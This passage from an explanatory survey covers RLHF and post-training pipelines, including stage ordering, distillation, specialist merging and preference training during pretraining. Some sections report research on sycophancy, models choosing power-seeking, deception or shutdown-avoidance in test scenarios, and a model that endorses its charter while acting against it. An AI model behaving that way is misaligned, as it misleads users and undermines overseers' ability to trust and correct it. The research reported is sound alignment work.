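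The problem looks worse in personal advice. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. In 39% of their answers, people approved of the behaviour someone described, and 11 AI models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had decided the writer was in the wrong.

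The same study included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. User ratings and return visits can therefore reward sycophancy even when it harms users' relationships, which would help explain why OpenAI's A/B test looked good.

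The trend over time depends on what researchers count. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by Gubailovsky, describes Stanford research which found that almost half of the known language model weaknesses it studied had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but that sycophancy was one of three that grew worse. A United Nations University (UNU) summary gives a sycophancy rate of 58% for three models on mathematical and medical questions, but that figure includes cases where a model rightly changed a wrong answer after the user objected.

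Results also vary by subject within a single product. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier flagged 9% of these conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

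## The order of RLHF and other stages in current post-training

InstructGPT's training had one reinforcement learning stage, RLHF, which came last. Current pipelines often have several, with rewards from programs, judges and teacher models as well as from human preferences. Developers differ widely in where they place RLHF among these stages.

### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

Tülu 3, from late 2024, kept preference training as the second stage and added RLVR as the third. The preference stage used DPO, so it was RLHF only in the loose sense. It made the model much better at chat and also helped with other skills. The RLVR stage was meant to improve core skills such as mathematics without weakening the rest. Lambert puts it at only about 10,000 prompts, a hundredth of the size of either earlier stage.

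DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, left general preferences until the end. Lambert describes four steps:

1. SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, which DeepSeek took from an earlier model called R1-Zero and filtered heavily.
2. RLVR on reasoning problems until benchmark scores levelled off.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples chosen by rejection sampling, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and one quarter general requests.
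4. Reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards for reasoning with reward models for general preferences.

Olmo 3's results suggest one advantage of this order. Its chat scores rose during preference training and fell during the reinforcement learning that followed. If the last stage still trains on preferences, no later stage can undo the gain. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe as R1.

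### Six pipelines from 2026

Recipes have diverged since then, as six open models from 2026 illustrate. Two come from NVIDIA, one with 30 billion parameters (Yang, Liu and colleagues, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026) and one with 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) comes from Meta, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the company Reflection, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The sixth is GLM-5. In the table, "RL" means reinforcement learning and "distillation" means on-policy distillation.

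| Model | Stages after the base model | Where human preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | SFT, reasoning RL, agentic RL, general RL, distillation | Reward models and human-written responses in general RL |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT, instruction RL, multi-domain RL, distillation, RLHF, long-context RL, code RL, software engineering RL | The RLHF stage, and one of the teachers in distillation |
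| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, RLVR, two rounds of distillation from specialised teachers | RLHF for the chat teacher, and partly for the teacher of instruction following and factuality |
| Muse Glimmer | SFT, distillation, multi-objective RL | RLHF within the last stage, and earlier through the teacher model |
| Beam | SFT and RL for two separate teachers, then distillation | RL for one of the two teachers |
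| K2-Horizon (largest version) | RL for five specialists, merging of their parameters, SFT | No RLHF stage named |

GLM-5's order is closest to R1's, since general preferences come in only after reasoning and agent tasks. Its general stage also uses fixed rules, so only part of it can count as RLHF. Training for one goal after another can erode earlier abilities, so GLM-5 ends with distillation to recover them. The teachers are versions of the model saved at the end of earlier stages. Each prompt comes from the training set of one of these versions, which acts as the teacher for that prompt. Distillation needs only one response per prompt, whereas GRPO in the reasoning stage used groups of 32.

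Muse Glimmer's developers put distillation earlier, between SFT and reinforcement learning, and found that this consistently led to better results than going straight from one to the other. The teacher is Muse Spark, Meta's frontier model. During most of pretraining, Muse Glimmer learned to match next-token probabilities from Muse Spark's own pretraining, which RLHF had not affected. Muse Spark's RLHF affected Muse Glimmer's post-training in more than one way. The developers collected Muse Spark's responses and records of tool use from several of its reinforcement learning and RLHF runs. They kept those with rewards above a threshold, favoured later checkpoints, and converted them into training conversations. Muse Glimmer then learned from Muse Spark's scores on tokens that Muse Glimmer had generated, and only after that went through RLHF itself. The finished model's evaluation scores therefore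 don't show the effect of its own RLHF alone.

K2-Horizon's largest model goes through reinforcement learning before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. Reinforcement learning starts from the mid-trained base model and produces separate specialists for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention. This is probably possible because mid-training already included agent tasks in the chat format. The developers then merge the specialists' parameters, which takes a few minutes, and use SFT to fix the remaining gaps. Two smaller versions also go through a brief preference stage at the end. The preference pairs come from the models' own repetitive loops, so this stage corrects a known fault rather than teaching the models what people prefer.

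### Why Nemotron-Cascade 2 trains on instructions first

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has the longest sequence in the table. Its reinforcement learning begins with about 180 steps on instructions that a program can check, such as keeping a response under 200 words. About 70 steps follow on a mixture of science questions, tool calls and structured output. Yang and colleagues combined these tasks because training on them together lowered none of their test scores and because the responses take similar amounts of time to generate and check. Distillation comes next, then about 30 steps of RLHF and about 30 on long documents. Programming and software engineering come last.

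The researchers put instruction training before RLHF because training on exact instructions can lower scores on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, while RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following. They could therefore improve instruction following as much as possible, then use RLHF to restore chat performance. This order also let them leave a reward model out of the instruction stage and gave them a strong teacher for distillation.

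The scores are consistent with this reasoning. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar, exact instructions, after instruction training and 82.9% when finished. These figures don't prove that RLHF does no harm, because distillation took place in between and may have restored some losses. RLHF clearly did harm in one version, which the researchers ran both with and without written reasoning. Chat training converged better, but instruction following dropped so far that they could not fully recover it, so they kept only the version with written reasoning.

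Yang and colleagues do not present their order as a general rule. The first Nemotron-Cascade did not begin with instruction training, and they changed the order because the model behaved differently after they improved the SFT data and added harder reinforcement learning tasks. Their evidence comes from observing individual stages, and they do not report running the whole pipeline in different orders.

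The RLHF stage lasts only 30 steps but uses about 460,000 comparisons. In each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. A generative reward model based on Qwen3 235B compares every pair of responses to the same prompt, which makes 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 per step. An adjustment for length and a bonus for good, concise responses keep responses from getting longer. People supplied preference data for training the reward model, so this is RLHF in the strict sense, although nobody judges the responses the policy writes during this stage.

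The researchers also make an exception for RLHF by using a KL penalty, which they generally leave out. They set its coefficient to 0.03 to preserve abilities in other areas. The learned reward is another reason for a penalty, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the long-document stage also relies on a language model as judge and has no penalty. The coefficient doesn't represent the same trade-off as InstructGPT's similar value of 0.02, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

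### What distillation copied from RLHF

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues ran RLHF and distillation from the same starting checkpoint and compared their ArenaHard scores.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched RLHF in creative writing in a third of the steps and did better on hard prompts. Each distillation step also uses fewer responses. If both runs used the settings reported for their stages, RLHF needed about 328,000 responses and distillation about 27,000.

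But this doesn't make RLHF unnecessary, because one of the three teachers was trained from the SFT model with RLHF. The second teacher was the SFT model, which was already strong in mathematics, and the third came from the instruction and multi-domain stages. The advantage on hard prompts may come from the second and third teachers, since such prompts often involve mathematics or code. A full estimate of the compute distillation requires would include training these teachers.

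The mathematics of RLHF helps explain why copying is faster. RLHF with a KL penalty in effect minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, while distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$. If the teacher had reached $\pi^*$, the two methods would have the same optimum and would differ only in how they deliver the signal. For a response $y$ with tokens $y_t$, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

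$$\sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

If the student starts as the reference model, each term on the left is the teacher's score for one token, and the terms add up to the response's reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for the prompt. RLHF would give the student only this total. A teacher already trained with RLHF provides a score for each token, so the student can learn directly which tokens the reward depends on. In practice, the teacher doesn't fully reach $\pi^*$, and the student also copies any errors the teacher learned from its reward model.

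RLHF still seems to have improved the model after distillation. The finished Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 in creative writing. If the pipeline continued from a checkpoint like the one in the table, the later stages added 2.7 and 7.7 points. The stages after RLHF focused on long documents and code, so most of the gain in creative writing probably came from the 30 steps of RLHF.

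### Specialists merged into one model

A single reinforcement learning stage becomes harder to balance as developers add tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra's RLVR stage covers about 15 areas, from software engineering to chat. Each step uses about 8,200 responses, with 16 per prompt, so an even split would give each area only about 34 prompts. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, this dilutes the training signal in each area, so NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teacher models and distilled their skills into one model.

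According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a technical report on this method. Kimi K3 has nine specialists and DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. Lambert adds that developers are far from unanimous about using it.

During merging, the specialist in each prompt's subject acts as the student model's teacher. Motif 3's developers switch off the task rewards then, so the student learns only from its teachers. MiMo-V2-Flash's training can combine task rewards with the teachers' signal, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

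Developers also differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the teacher gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Motif 3's method scores only the token the student picked. The score is −0.34 for the first token, 0.69 for the second and 0 for the third. The average is −0.10, but any single score may be far from that. The methods used for Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4 compare the full distributions, which removes this noise but requires the system to handle a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

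The final Nemotron 3 Ultra model learns from teacher models' token probabilities on its own responses, and RLHF mainly shapes the chat teacher. NVIDIA trained this teacher in several RLHF iterations, tested it after each one, and collected data to address the weaknesses it found. More capable policies had become better at exploiting smaller reward models, so the company built a new generative reward model from Ultra's SFT version. This reward model can follow written principles, so developers can change what it rewards between iterations without retraining it. NVIDIA also mixed some RLHF into the training of the teacher for instruction following and factuality, to keep it helpful and stop it from overfitting to automatic checks.

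Merging works best when the teachers and the student have a common origin. NVIDIA found that teachers from very different training pipelines combined poorly. The student's responses were unlike those teachers' training data, which probably made the teachers' scores unreliable. Light SFT on the teachers' data before merging reduced the mismatch. *MOPD* (2026) reports a similar problem with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training was stable when the mathematics teacher came from the same starting model as the student. With a teacher from a different starting model, training became increasingly unstable, and one such run collapsed around step 18.

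In these pipelines, SFT is therefore also used to make future teachers and students behave similarly. About 58% of the SFT examples for Beam's alignment teacher also appear in the data for its other teacher, and the developers found that this overlap made merging faster.

NVIDIA went through the cycle twice. After the first merger, it trained new teachers from the merged model and combined them with some of the old ones in a second round. The model from the RLVR stage was the teacher in areas without a specialist.

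### Human labels in Beam's alignment teacher

Beam has only two teachers. One learns coding, mathematics, search and other agent work. The alignment teacher learns safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Beam's developers describe their method for training helpfulness as similar to RLHF and RLAIF.

Every two weeks, people judge responses from the latest checkpoints and from comparable outside models on 200 to 300 prompts. They choose between pairs and rate nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone. Five people label each pair, and the developers average the three ratings that agree most, which treats the other two as noise. Llama 2's developers collected 1.4 million comparisons to train reward models, but Reflection uses far fewer to calibrate language models that act as judges. During reinforcement learning, a judge compares each new response with a fixed one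 from another model and assigns one of five levels of preference.

Fresh labels were useful because the raters' priorities changed as the responses improved. For early, weak versions of the model, raters' overall preference depended most on whether a response covered the whole request, but later it depended more on focus. A judge calibrated only once would probably have kept rewarding coverage, and longer responses along with it. Fresh labels also help detect when a policy raises the judge's score in ways people don't like.

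Training on tool use led the model to ask needless questions in ordinary chats, because some tasks had required it to ask a simulated user for missing details. Reflection added two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer. It weighted each penalty according to how precisely its detector matched human labels, and the needless questions became less common. Having a separate chat teacher didn't prevent the problem, because the alignment teacher's training also included tool use.

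### How SFT sets up reinforcement learning

Beam's developers also worked out a formula for how quickly reinforcement learning changes a habit left by SFT. Let $p$ be the share of responses that show the habit and $L = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ its log odds. Under GRPO,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,c\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $c$ is a constant for the training set-up. The value $g$ is the reward advantage of responses with the habit over those without it, measured in standard deviations within a group. Reinforcement learning spreads the habit if $g$ is positive, suppresses it if $g$ is negative, and leaves it near its SFT level if $g$ is close to zero.

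The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all responses and 0.0099 for one that appears in 1%. With the same reward advantage, the rare behaviour's log odds grow about 25 times more slowly. This is a reason to put SFT first, since a small number of examples can make a behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

Reflection used SFT and then reinforcement learning to teach abstention. The model seldom admitted that it didn't know an answer, so the developers added SFT examples in which about two thirds of the responses abstained and one third were correct. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. The developers chose questions on which the model's responses received different rewards, because GRPO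 learns from those differences. Confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same.

To test the theory, the developers estimated the constant $c$ from a single run. Across 318 runs, a related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several attempts. The developers also used the formula to find unwanted habits that reinforcement learning was likely to amplify, such as template-like structure and needless formatting, and changed the data or reward to suppress them. They tested only one model family, so $c$ would have to be estimated again for another recipe.

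### What merging can lose

A merged model can score almost as well as its teachers and still lose abilities that the distillation data doesn't cover. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 8B. On mathematics tests close to the training data, students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores. On harder tests, they scored 2–16% below the model they had started from.

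The teachers contributed to the student's decline on the harder tests, because their own specialised training had made them worse on those tests. But even with a stronger teacher, Qwen3 32B, which was better than the student on most of the tests, the student still ended 3.7% below its starting level on the harder ones. Combining a capable teacher with broader data removed the loss.

Distillation nevertheless lowered performance less than joint reinforcement learning on all the tasks. The merged students lost an average of 11.2 points on the harder mathematics tests, compared with 15.7 points for joint training.

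The students also had trouble combining skills from different teachers. In one experiment, distillation raised the student's scores on all three tests of coding and long-document reading, but on coding tasks with long inputs the student did no better than before and worse than either teacher. Wang and colleagues did not test conversation, so it is unclear how well a student keeps a chat teacher's manner on requests unlike the distillation prompts. The student seems most likely to fall short when a user wants several things at once, such as a tactful explanation of a failed coding task, and each teacher has learned only one of them.

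### What the leading labs disclose

Lambert says the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Their published statements confirm that they still use human preferences but seldom specify at which stage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers who do "preference selection", and the one for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data in reinforcement learning. Neither statement gives the order of the stages or how much of the reward comes from people. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update does give an order, with SFT first and then reinforcement learning on several rewards at once.

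Meta's description of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, shows that Muse Spark has been through several RLHF runs, since Muse Glimmer's developers collected training data from those runs. Meta distinguishes them from other reinforcement learning runs, but the description doesn't show how the two kinds of run fit together in Muse Spark's own pipeline.

### RLHF's share of the compute

RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for SFT, but this was only about 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about 5,000 of its 2.79 million GPU-hours for post-training, or 0.2%, including both SFT and reinforcement learning. A year later, DeepSeek reported that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 took more than 10% as much compute as pretraining it.

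Reflection went further with Beam, running reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 processors. That is about 7 million processor-hours if all of them worked throughout. The models generated more than 100 million responses, about 400 times as many as InstructGPT's policy did. Test scores were still improving as the developers added compute.

Most of this growth probably comes from tasks with checkable results, not from RLHF. Beam's total covers both teachers, and its developers describe the alignment teacher's runs as shorter. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained for 4.7 days with reinforcement learning and 8.6 days with SFT, and its developers don't call any stage RLHF.

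In Nemotron-Cascade 2, RLHF took 30 steps, or about 8% of the roughly 355 steps in the instruction, multi-domain, RLHF and long-document stages and the first part of the software engineering stage. Each step used 2,048 responses. Including the programming stage and the rest of software engineering would lower RLHF's share. RLHF responses were also much shorter, at up to 16,000 tokens, compared with up to 118,000 in the programming stage.

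RLHF's share of compute may be larger than it appears from these numbers, because judging responses takes a lot of computation. The policy uses 3 billion parameters for each token it generates, whereas the reward model uses 22 billion and generates reasoning about 120 pairs of responses for every prompt. Replacing human judges with a large generative model removes much of the labelling but adds computation that RLVR often avoids, because a test program can run on ordinary processors.

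## Human preferences applied during pretraining

The pipelines described so far train on human preferences only after pretraining. By then the model has learned to continue an insult or a piece of careless code as readily as any other text, and RLHF has to make those continuations less likely. Researchers have also tried applying preferences during pretraining, to change what the model learns to imitate.

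### Good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of applying preferences during pretraining, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three goals: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. Software rather than people judged the text. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, a name detector and pattern matching counted personal details, and a style checker counted violations in each line of code.

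The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using these scores.

| Method | What it does with the scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score | Little unwanted text, but the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Tags each sentence or line as good or bad | Best trade-off overall |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring segments | Large gain on toxicity, small gains on the other two |
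| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its score | Small gain, some loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting a predicted score | Small gain, some loss of ability |

Reward-weighted regression helped little in practice, although in theory it leads to the same distribution as the RLHF optimum, with the training text in place of the reference model.

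Conditional training keeps the ordinary next-token loss and changes only the training text. One of two special tokens goes before each segment, depending on whether the segment's score reaches a threshold. When the model is used, the prompt ends with the "good" token so that the model produces good text. For example, if continuations A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and only A scores below the threshold, a perfectly trained model would never write A after the "good" token. It would write B and C with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, which keeps their original proportions. The model would still have learned from the documents that contain A, which filtering would discard.

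Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The tagged models did slightly better than ordinary ones on a reading test but worse at writing working code, and their output was somewhat less varied. They resisted hostile prompts better, but when InstructGPT wrote ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks, the amount of unwanted text was still rising in the last round.

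To compare early with late feedback, Korbak and colleagues switched ordinary models to conditional training partway through pretraining. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth. Models given tags earlier also saw more tagged text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. It also doesn't compare pretraining with RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

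The method suits qualities that a program can score one sentence at a time. Helpfulness is harder to score on web pages, because most of them don't answer anyone's request.

### Teaching the reward model from public votes

The reward model can have a pretraining stage of its own. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) added one between ordinary pretraining and training on a small set of comparisons. This stage used millions of pairs of texts from public websites. On Stack Exchange and Reddit, votes show which answer or comment readers preferred. On Wikipedia, the version containing an edit that was quickly reverted as vandalism counts as the worse one.

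Askell and colleagues used the usual Bradley-Terry loss but got better results when they rearranged the pairs. If readers preferred A to B, the model learned to rank A labeled "good" above A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" above B labeled "good". After fine-tuning on 500 new comparisons, this version was about five percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original rankings. The researchers suspect that learning a forum's exact ranking partly hinders the model, because it has to unlearn that ranking when the new judges care about different things. The extra stage helped only models with more than about a billion parameters, and it helped most when new comparisons were scarce.

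Alibaba's Qwen team later tried this on a much larger scale. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. What the models gained depended on the kind of test:

- Models of every size got steadily better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers as the data grew.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, mainly the larger models improved.
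- On tests of subjective preference, more data and larger models brought no consistent gain.

Style explains part of the last result, because the models favoured long or elaborate answers less as training went on, while some of the subjective tests give such answers higher scores. In a smaller trial, a model trained only on votes from the mathematics forum predicted general human preferences as well as one trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, with about 63% accuracy. So reward models seem to learn from forum votes mostly what makes an answer correct and relevant, which carries over between subjects. Forum votes are a poor substitute for asking people which tone or length they like, but training on them works well as a starting point before training on ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues report gains of 4–8% on internal evaluations when they used the model in Qwen's RLHF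 pipeline.

### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) changed the training text itself. AI models rated web text for harm from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote text rated 1 to 3 to explain the context and risks. Text rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and articles that explain why the request is wrong. The researchers also inserted a warning token at random places in harmful text. When the model generates text, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to this token. Korbak and colleagues did the reverse and prompted the model with the good tag.

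They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, tuned them on instructions and refusals, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm rating of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
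| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | 8.4% |

Before any fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 44% of the time with the ordinary base model and 11% with the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning brought all the models close to zero, but the difference reappeared after mathematics training weakened the ordinary model's refusals. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the warning tokens were first introduced in instruction tuning, compared with about 8% when they were part of pretraining.

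Filtering alone made the model less safe, probably because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn to recognise it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the same in their base models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They started with only safe text and added the rewritten material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the material was added after 20% or 60%. With the search procedure that uses warning tokens, adding it from the start was best. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models using ordinary sampling were safest when it had been added at 0% or 20%. No single starting point was best in every test, but never adding the material was a poor choice in most of them.

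### Text about how AI behaves

Developers can also express their preferences by pretraining on documents that describe how an AI should act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic news articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves either well or badly.

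The researchers then had each model act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions. The bad option typically helped the assistant gain power, deceive someone or avoid shutdown. There were two sets of these questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Text about AI | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
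| Whatever the web contains | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second set makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised the right answers. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that the model already represents clearly. These effects may be weaker after a large company's post-training, since the post-training here involved no reinforcement learning and its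 safety data dealt mostly with misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by an AI.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter.

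The 2% figure exaggerates how easily the model's behavior changed. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so those 164 were the only evidence in fine-tuning about which one to follow, and they all favored profit. Still, the result shows that a few contrary examples can outweigh early documents, even though such documents can determine behavior that later training leaves open, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

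In conversation, the model recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a test that asked about its values would have missed the change in its choices. The effect of early documents also transferred only partly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, with compliance on two such rules rising from 19% to 53%. In a separate experiment with Gemma 4, mid-training on the charter raised charter-following by 34% after SFT but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

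### A post-trained model as teacher during pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) applies something close to RLAIF during pretraining. The method splits documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, a post-trained judge compares the original text, a rewrite by a post-trained model, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training, judging them on quality, safety or factual accuracy. The model then learns from the best and worst candidates by online DPO, or imitates the best one alone. Early in training the original or the rewrite usually wins, and later the model's own attempts win more often. The method leaves the text before each chunk unchanged, so when that text is offensive, the model practises continuing it in an acceptable way.

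Most experiments continued the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Training for quality produced continuations that a judge model rated above the original model's 86.3% of the time. Training for accuracy raised the average on factual tests from 42.3 to 57.6, and training for safety raised the safety average from 76.9 to 91.1. GPT-OSS-120B judged outputs both during training for quality and accuracy and in most of the evaluation, so some of those gains may reflect biases specific to that model.

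In models trained from scratch, imitating the teacher's rewrites raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 but barely changed quality. When the teacher also judged the model's own attempts against the rewrites, safety rose only to 97.5, but the win rate against the fully pretrained Llama model rose from 1.3% to 32.4%. Judging also takes the most compute, because comparing 16 attempts with one another requires 120 comparisons for every 128 tokens of text. Comparing each attempt with a single reference took less compute but worked less well.

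The preferences in this method come from the teacher model's post-training, so human judgements that shaped one model can influence the next from early in its training.

### Reinforcement learning that predicts text

Other methods use reinforcement learning in pretraining without preferences. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons in writing about what comes next in a document and receives a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the real text, and 0 otherwise. The experiment was more limited than the title suggests, because training started from a model that had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and the corpus was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Reasoning raised accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 23.8%.

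Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from a real base model and used a finer reward:

$$r = \log \frac{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c)}{\bar{p}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

Here $c$ is a thought that the model writes before it predicts token $x_t$, and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.20 to 0.30, the reward is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. Training with this reward raised the average score of Qwen3 1.7B Base on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After identical SFT and RLVR, the two models averaged 42.5 and 39.9, so about half of the advantage remained.

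These methods show that reinforcement learning can be used before SFT. They don't train the model on human preferences, however, because the reward measures only how well the model predicts the text of a document. If the document continues with an insult, a thought that helps the model predict the insult receives a reward.

### Base models that have already met assistants

Pretraining and post-training data have also become harder to tell apart. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes two phases of mid-training before any SFT. The first adds reasoning traces and demonstrations of problem solving, and the second adds records of tool use and of agents performing tasks. Such a model has already trained on much of what SFT used to introduce. Tice and colleagues likewise included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training so that their base models would learn the format of the tests.

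Chatbot text also enters pretraining data unintentionally, through the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a comparatively uncontaminated example of a model before alignment. A base model trained on many chatbot answers can imitate their structure and tone, including habits the chatbots acquired through RLHF. On the persona account, such a model has already learned the character that post-training will select.

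This makes it harder to measure what a later stage adds. Lambert describes experiments in which Qwen base models improved on mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so the likely cause is that the models had already been trained on very similar problems. Similarly, if a base model becomes a polite assistant after very little RLHF, it may have learned some of that behavior during pretraining, from text generated by another company's preference-trained model.

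### Early or late

The main argument for applying preferences early is that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. Maini and colleagues' results with warning tokens support this. Baines and colleagues' result seems to contradict it, although their model could still recite the charter after it had stopped following it. Fine-tuning may leave early knowledge in place but change which part of it the model acts on. Robustness is also a risk for developers, because the effects of a mistake in the early data would be just as hard to remove.

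Preferences applied after pretraining are easier to change. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 processor-hours, for models far smaller than the leading ones, and changing how the assistant should behave would require another run. With RLHF or Constitutional AI, developers can collect new labels or rewrite a principle and repeat a much shorter stage. They can also give feedback on the model's answers to actual requests, which it can't produce while it is still learning to write.

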